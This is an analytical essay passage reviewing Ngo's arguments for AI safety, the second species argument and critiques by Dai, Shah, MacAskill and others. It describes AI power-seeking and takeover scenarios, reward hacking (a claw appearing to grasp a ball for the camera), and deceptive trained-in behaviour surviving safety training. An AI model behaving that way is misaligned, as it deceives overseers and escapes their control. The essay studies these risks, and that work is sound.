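Ngo agreed that giving the power to a committee would probably lead to less erratic decisions than giving it to one person. But as the committee grew, it would run into the well-known problems of democracy, and he doubted that democracy would hold up for millennia. He also reported a suggestion from Alex Zhu, who had commented on a draft, that a person and a civilisation face much the same problem because both consist of parts that often have different goals.

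A reader on LessWrong proposed a way to avoid leaving the same mind in control for a billion years. A stored copy of the person's brain would run for 30 days, then hand control to a fresh copy of the original, and the cycle would repeat. There would be about twelve billion handovers over a billion years, and no copy would be more than a month older than the original. The scheme would prevent slow drift but also moral learning, and any mistake in the original would last forever. Each copy would also have to rely on its predecessors' notes to understand a world that had changed beyond recognition, and errors could build up in those notes. The reader granted that even the wisest group might choose badly in a strange enough situation.

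Ngo thought AGI might help by reducing drift in people's values, and that people might be able to postpone the problem until civilisation was stable. Postponing it is safe only if nobody makes an irreversible decision in the meantime.

Wei Dai replied to Ngo's list with a related argument he had been making for years, the "argument from philosophical difficulty". A good long-term future seems to depend on correctly answering many philosophical questions that people find hard. For example, a civilisation that ran trillions of simulated minds would need to know whether they could suffer. Dai at first saw three ways for this to go well. People could solve all the important problems in advance and program the answers into an AI, or understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program that in. Failing both, the AI could learn philosophical reasoning from humans or use simulations of them.

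Other people later made two more proposals. Humanity could halt technological progress before colonising space and spend thousands or millions of years thinking. Or AIs could defer to their users, and enough of those users could care about philosophy to protect a fair share of the universe until they found the answers. Dai developed his ideas about human safety partly in reply to the second proposal, to show how hard it would be to keep those users safe.

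The five routes could fail for the same reasons. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of working, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one worked. But Dai expected competition, coordination failures and human weakness to threaten all five, and a race that left no time to solve philosophy in advance would also make a long pause unlikely. The argument also assumes that philosophical questions have answers that people can get wrong. Someone who thinks ethics is only a matter of preference has less to fear, although people can be mistaken about their preferences too.

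Dai returned to the subject on LessWrong in November 2025 and distinguished legible safety problems from illegible ones. Company leaders and politicians can understand legible problems and will probably hold back an AI until someone has solved them, but they may release it despite illegible problems because they don't see them. He concluded that work on legible problems may have little value, or even do harm by bringing deployment forward. Philosophical difficulty is a clear example of an illegible problem, since no test before release would reveal that a model's moral philosophy was subtly wrong.

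### Misuse and vulnerabilities

Argument 5 also assumes that alignment succeeds, but the four dangers Ngo listed are much nearer. AIs that do science better than people could invent very destructive weapons, which someone might use out of malice or folly. Rulers could use AI to manipulate the public, or to automate surveillance and enforcement so thoroughly that nobody could ever remove them from power. A bug could turn a huge project, such as engineering the climate, into a catastrophe. Hackers could attack critical infrastructure, including the AIs that run it, by feeding a model inputs designed to fool it or by tampering with its training data.

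Ngo pointed to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis for the weapons route. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly beneficial balls and some mixed ones, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His example is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from common materials. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless humanity greatly improves its preventive policing and global governance. But surveillance good enough to stop every bomb-maker would also be useful to the dictator in Ngo's second route.

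*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates accidents and misuse from misaligned goals, partly because they assume different capabilities. The misaligned-goals scenario typically requires AGI, while misuse can begin much earlier. The paper describes a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Such designs are still far from being weapons, because someone has to make and deliver the chemicals. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.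 It also found that the remaining material barriers were hard to assess.

Dai asked how Ngo distinguished argument 5 from argument 4, since both seemed to be about humans being unsafe. Ngo replied with a hypothetical in which a few particularly wise and benevolent people rule the world, with an AGI that obeys their practical commands but can't help them with ethics. Ngo held that argument 5 would no longer apply, because no terrorist or dictator could get hold of the AGI. He thought argument 4 still would, because nobody knows whether such rulers, or any institution they set up, would remain good over the very long term.

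The test works well for weapons and tyranny but less well for Ngo's third route. Wise, well-meaning rulers could still order a climate project that failed because of a software bug. Dai accepted the distinction but disliked the labels. He would call both arguments "human safety problems", one short-term and one long-term, just as people use "AI safety problems" for both short-term and long-term problems. His own posts had focused on the long-term problems only because the short-term ones were already widely recognised.

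### Large impacts

Argument 6.1, the comparison with the industrial revolution, doesn't depend on a specific account of how things go wrong. Shah wrote in 2019 that he was most motivated by a similar argument, that AI will have a great impact and it is worth some effort to make that impact good.

Past growth makes another economic jump on the scale of the industrial revolution easier to imagine. According to Christiano's figures in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, the world economy took more than 1,500 years to double around ten thousand years ago, about 150 years in the seventeenth century and about 15 in the twentieth. Another tenfold acceleration would make it double every eighteen months. Christiano thought much faster growth shouldn't surprise anyone, though he didn't think the trend supported a reliable prediction.

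In his 2018 talk in London, Garfinkel pointed out that a large impact isn't enough to make something a priority. People must also have feasible ways to improve its long-term effects, and they may not have had any during the industrial revolution. Someone in 1780 who foresaw factories and railways might have had no idea how to help people in 2026.

Ngo guessed that AI will develop faster than the industrial revolution did, so power will be more concentrated during the transition and its long-term effects should be easier to influence. This is plausible for people who can reach the few companies and governments that matter, but everyone else may find it harder to have any influence. A fast transition leaves less time to work out what to ask for. The influence also has to last, because a good decision whose effects fade within a few decades will do little for the long-term future. This is why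 lock-in, where values or institutions become very hard to change, matters to the argument. Garfinkel discussed lock-in in his 2020 interview with Lempel and colleagues.

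## Whether the arguments are distinct, and what their number shows

Ngo found six arguments for the importance of AI safety and took their spread as weak evidence against their quality, although a conclusion normally becomes more likely as people find more arguments for it. He wrote that weak arguments are easy to make up and that a single strong one outweighs them all. He was also uneasy about how the reasons had changed over time. If a field keeps its conclusion while its members give new reasons for it, they may be rationalising, which Ngo thought was especially worrying when a community considers the belief important.

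On the other side, Ngo offered an analogy that he credited to Beth Barnes. If there had been an anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s or early 1940s, before anyone had built a bomb, some members might have feared that governments would use nuclear weapons deliberately, and others that the weapons would go off by accident, set off a much larger chain reaction than anyone expected, or destabilise politics. They would have disagreed about as much as AI safety advocates do now, and they would still have been right to worry. Physicists later ruled out a chain reaction that would ignite the atmosphere, but deliberate use remained just as dangerous.

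The analogy explains why a real danger might attract many arguments, but not why those arguments would change. Barnes's campaigners have all four worries at once. To resemble the history that bothered Ngo, they would have to start with the runaway chain reaction, lose that argument, and only then begin to worry about accidents and politics. The discussion that followed was mainly about whether anything like this had happened in AI safety.

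### How the reasons changed

Readers received the post warmly, and Aaron Gertler praised it on the EA Forum for summarising many points of view without trying to persuade anyone. Wei Dai, an early participant in these discussions, raised the most substantial objection. He recalled that many of the other arguments had been there from the start, but people later wrote them up less clearly or emphasised them less than the danger of maximisers. For example, Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should act on "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Dai saw this as a clear response to the human safety problem. Early advocates also hoped for a "singleton", a power without rivals, partly because they feared that competition between many AIs would end badly, as in argument 3. Dai therefore thought it unfair to suggest that Yudkowsky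 and Bostrom had kept their conclusion and changed their reasons.

Ngo apologised and rewrote the passage. The sentence that Dai quoted had been about "your conclusions" and "your reasons". The new one is about the conclusions and reasons of a field, and it describes the evidence as weak. Ngo then listed four changes that he thought had taken place over the previous decade:

1. Researchers had become much more concerned about target loading.
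2. They paid less attention to AIs that improve their own design and more to what happens when hardware scales up, and more of them expected a slow takeoff.
3. They considered prosaic alignment more important and more tractable.
4. Several people had seriously criticised the use of coherence arguments to predict that an AGI would be a maximiser.

Ngo suggested three explanations, which could all be partly true. New people might have joined because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and developed their own. Some of the original advocates might have changed their minds. Or the early advocates might have stressed some of their beliefs too much or been misunderstood, so that only the emphasis had changed. He thought the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety.

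Dai agreed that the changes were real and went beyond emphasis. But he said that even an important field would have some newcomers who disagreed and some veterans who changed their minds, and he saw no more of this than he would expect. Ngo replied that he had found more changes than he had expected, which might lower his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". Dai then realised that he had misread Ngo, and accepted that someone in that position should become slightly less confident.

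They were right to agree, provided that such changes are more common in fields with unfounded worries than in fields with a real problem. Suppose, to use invented figures, that arguments change this much in 60 per cent of fields with unfounded worries and 40 per cent of fields with a real problem. Someone who was 80 per cent confident that AI safety mattered should then become about 73 per cent confident. But it isn't obvious that such changes are more common when the worries are unfounded, since people who are rationalising may also refuse to revise anything.

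In *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a collection of reviewers' comments on a later report by Ngo, Buck Shlegeris at first rejected the claim that utility functions tell us little about what an agent will do. After reading the replies, he wrote that he had changed his mind. He gave up a premise of argument 1 because others had good objections to it, as researchers in a healthy field should.

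Tom Adamczewski gave a more systematic history in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, which he wrote at the Future of Humanity Institute in February 2019 and published in May. He started from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which relies heavily on the assumption of a sudden jump in capabilities. Because of the jump, one AI can get far enough ahead to dominate the world, people can't solve alignment by trial and error, and a misaligned AI may behave well until it is strong enough to turn on them. Christiano and Grace argued that alignment is a problem even without a jump. Others pointed instead to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were generally less detailed, and that the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale.

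This is closer to the pattern that worried Ngo, because critics attacked a premise and some advocates went on without it. But the early arguments were more varied than Adamczewski's outline suggests. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that early writers also worried about whether an AI that modified itself would keep its values, a concern that doesn't depend on a sudden jump. The more recent worry about arms races does depend on people expecting such a jump. Both points support Dai's memory of the period.

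In the EA Forum discussion of *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, David Moss said it would be suspicious if people had lost their original reason for a belief and then found another. But he thought several good reasons may support the same conclusion from the start, and that Ngo had not ruled this out. Moss also thought some of the positions were so close that people might move between them just by thinking more clearly, for instance from "we can't describe what we value" to "we can't make an agent try to do it". Ngo agreed that there was little cause for concern, but gave the counterexample that newer researchers seemed to consider an intelligence explosion less likely, although it was a key part of argument 1.

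Another reader, cole_haus, suggested that a good outcome has several requirements and that each person worries about the one they think is hardest to meet. If four independent requirements each have a 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is 66 per cent. On this view, a longer list of arguments should make people more worried, as long as each argument identifies a real requirement.

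Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, treats argument 6 as the source of the others. Shah argues that AI will have large impacts and that nobody has a strong story about why these must be good. Since the future is hard to predict, people who try to make this broad worry specific will come up with different scenarios. Shah was probably most worried about argument 1, restated in terms of goal-directedness, and argument 2.

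Shah's account explains why there are so many different arguments without assuming that anyone rationalised. It also means that refuting one scenario should reduce the broad worry only a little, which makes it hard to say what evidence would reduce that worry a lot. People who rely on this account still need to examine the specific scenarios, because "the impacts may not be good" is true of most important technologies.

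### Two tests of distinctness

Asking whether the arguments depend on the same facts is a stricter test of whether they are distinct than Ngo's own definition. Ngo estimates that arguments 1 and 2, and to a lesser degree argument 3, would be weaker if AGI took the form of the services Drexler describes, so all three must rely to some extent on AGI being an agent.

DavidRooke, whose question had prompted this estimate, thought that argument 6.2 should be affected too, because a collection of services is not a species. Ngo admitted that 6.2 described AI as a species but wasn't sure that this conflicted with Drexler's view. To rule out the argument, Drexler would have to make the very strong claim that AI will never be agent-like. Another reader, Peter McCluskey, added that Drexler seemed to accept somewhat modified versions of most of the six arguments as reasons to be somewhat worried. Rooke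 still had a point, since the comparison with a species is frightening because species compete for control, which a translation service doesn't do.

A reader on LessWrong also struggled to see the difference between arguments 2 and 3. He wrote that the prosaic alignment problem exists only because nobody knows how to make an agent that tries to do what people want, and asked whether argument 3 was just a concrete scenario in which argument 2 leads to catastrophe. Ngo replied that the scenario in argument 3 could come about through target loading, which by then he mostly called inner misalignment, but also through outer misalignment. For example, a company's AI might take over its market because it had learned the wrong goal in training, or because the company had rewarded it for profit and it had learned to pursue profit.

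Ngo agreed, though, that the two arguments were different types of thing. Argument 2 gives a reason why an AI might have the wrong goals, while argument 3 describes how AIs with the wrong goals could end up with the world's resources. He said that, partly because of this, he no longer thought the post disentangled the arguments satisfactorily, and he promised to add a note at the top.

In that note, Ngo describes arguments 1, 2, 3 and 6.2 as facets of one core argument, the "second species argument". He adds that he no longer really thinks of argument 4 as an AI safety problem. He doesn't mention arguments 5 and 6.1, so presumably he still considered them separate.

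### The second species argument

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, set out the core argument in a report of about 15,000 words. He had meant only to summarise other people's arguments, but he was dissatisfied with them. The early ones were less relevant to modern machine learning, and the recent ones were brief and scattered. The result represented his own views much more than the list of 2019 had. He defended the claim that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that:

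1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. These AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours.
4. They will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

The four facets fit together in this structure. Argument 1 already contained a version of every premise. Argument 2 gives a reason to believe premise 3, argument 3 describes how economic forces could make premise 4 true, and argument 6.2 outlines the whole argument but omits the reasons for thinking that the AIs would be misaligned agents.

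In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo ranked the premises by his confidence in each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He was most confident in premise 1, followed by 4, 3 and 2. He gave no figures, but probabilities of 90, 60, 70 and 80 per cent for premises 1 to 4 would fit his order, and multiplying them gives about 30 per cent for the whole argument. A person can therefore think each step more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

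Drexler and Shah had attacked the maximiser argument on the point made in premise 2, and Ngo did not use utility functions to defend it. In his interview with Filan, he discussed the properties he used instead, including self-awareness, planning, choosing actions by their consequences, and caring about what happens on a large scale. An AI can have more or less of each. Ngo conceded in the report that his arguments about an AGI's goals might rely too much on comparing it to a person, but he didn't see how to avoid this, because humans succeeded through their drive to survive and thrive as well as their intelligence.

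One of the reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought that AIs might not need especially ambitious goals to be dangerous. The Europeans who colonised the Americas, for example, did not value cheap cotton enormously, but they had power over the local people and cared so little about them that a small gain was reason enough to enslave them. Ngo agreed and planned to revise the report accordingly. If Kokotajlo is right, a weaker version of premise 2 may be enough, but people who use it have to show how AIs with modest goals would gain that much power.

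AI Impacts lists some objections to the comparison with a species. One is that a calculator is far better than any human at sums, but this doesn't give it power over anyone. That shows superiority at one task isn't enough, but premise 1 is about intelligence across the board. Another objection is that humans may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to culture, which lets them store knowledge and pass it on. Ngo's report partly answers this, because he expected AGIs to learn from one another and developers to make many copies of them. Joe Carlsmith considers the second species argument the most succinct case for AI risk, but he also calls it "very far from airtight logic".

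The philosopher Will MacAskill raised a different problem in his comments on the draft. He already accepted that AIs would one day drive history, probably towards outcomes that today's readers wouldn't want. He thought the controversial claims were that this would happen within our lifetimes, that it would happen fast, and that people could have a lasting effect on it. Ngo replied that he didn't want the argument to depend on a takeoff of less than a month, and that a takeoff of less than a decade was fairly plausible. He argued that people could have a lasting influence by changing the goals of the first AGIs. MacAskill agreed in the case of a fast transition to a single dominant AI, but he thought the effects of any change would be much harder to predict if many generations of AIs gradually took over the economy. The second species argument is therefore open to the same question as argument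 6.1, which is whether anyone can improve AI's impact even if that impact is large.

### What Ngo left out

Ngo seems to classify argument 3 differently in his note and his report. In the note, he includes it in the second species argument. In the report's conclusion, he places Christiano's "going out with a whimper" scenario outside that argument, among the structural changes that AI might cause, such as a greater concentration of economic power. He was inclined to give arguments based on such changes little credence until people had explored them more thoroughly.

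The first part of *What failure looks like*, the whimper, is about the pursuit of measurable goals. The second part, about AIs that seek influence, fits easily into the second species argument. The two texts can probably best be reconciled by reading argument 3 as a story about misaligned agents that gain control by economic means. But in practice, misaligned agents are hard to distinguish from flawed measures. Christiano's automated police force, for example, could be an agent with a bad goal or just a bad way of measuring crime. The case for structural harm is also more detailed now than it was in 2020, because Kulveit and colleagues have set out how it could happen even with aligned AIs.

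Ngo doesn't explain in the note why he dropped argument 4, but his other remarks suggest a reason. He told Filan that by "aligned" he meant roughly "obedient", and that making sure people use obedient systems well is a job for AI governance. This division changes how we classify argument 4 but doesn't answer it. An emperor whose values decay over a million years is still a serious problem, though not one for people who design AIs.

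Ngo still saw dangers other than misaligned agents. In the same interview, he divided his worry about existential risk from AI into roughly 50 per cent alignment, 25 per cent failures of governance related to alignment, and 25 per cent misuse or conflicts that rapid technological change might set off. The last category is close to argument 5.

### The argument restated for machine learning

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022, last revised March 2025), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann rebuilt the argument around a specific way of making AGI. They assume that developers train a large network to predict data and then refine it with rewards learned from human feedback, much as developers have trained chat assistants. They argue that an AGI made this way would probably learn to exploit mistakes in the feedback when it expected nobody to notice, acquire misaligned goals that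 extend beyond its training, and seek power to achieve them.

The paper gives examples of the first step. In one experiment, human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. To cheat selectively, a system must also know something about its own situation. When the researchers asked an early version of GPT-4 about such things as its architecture and training, it answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly.

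Premise 3, too, has several arguments for it. The people giving feedback may repeatedly make the same mistake, so that the system learns to be convincing instead of truthful. The system may also come to value the reward signal itself, or something that usually accompanies reward, such as having more resources. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that these arguments overlap but think any one could be enough.

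They also try to strengthen premise 2, in which Ngo had been least confident. They argue that planning towards goals is useful and that developers will therefore push systems further in this direction, but they don't claim that present networks have extensive goals. As evidence that a goal can spread beyond its training, they cite a model that learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French. But the goal that spread was obedience, so the example supports optimists about as well as pessimists. Their evidence on deception is also limited. Researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave after a certain date, and the behaviour often survived safety training in the largest models. This shows that deception can be hard to remove once it exists, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

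### Counting arguments that share a premise

How the arguments depend on each other matters more than how many there are. The four facets of the second species argument, together with arguments 5 and 6.1, make six. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being sound and they are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, so the chance that at least one is sound is about 47 per cent.

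Now suppose the four facets share a premise, for example that AGIs will be agents with large-scale goals. The premise has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and if it is true, each facet independently has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. Each facet still has a 10 per cent chance overall. If the premise is true, the chance that at least one of the four is sound is 94 per cent, so the overall chance is about 19 per cent. Adding the two independent arguments raises the chance that at least one argument is sound to 34 per cent.

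The same evidence also has a larger effect in the second case. Disproving the shared premise would defeat all four facets at once and lower the total to 19 per cent. The figures are made up, and an argument can be sound without a catastrophe being certain. But the figures illustrate how someone who counts six arguments without noticing the shared premise could become too confident.

Other people have counted differently. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* begins with "competent non-aligned agents", whose premises are very similar to Ngo's four. It lists the second species argument separately, though Ngo would regard the two as the same argument. A reader of Ngo's post had once counted close to a hundred risks from AI, and thought they could all be compressed into a single argument about a dangerous new technology. The total can be one, six, ten or a hundred depending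 on how people count, so it is very weak evidence of how worried anyone should be.

Ngo's impression that people worry about AI for different reasons came from one conference. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety ideas and their reactions to the arguments. The experts fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. This split resembles the disagreement over premise 2. While 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any final goal leads to the same subgoals. So at least 57 per cent shared the concern without having heard the term for a central step in argument 1. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments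 may make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them.
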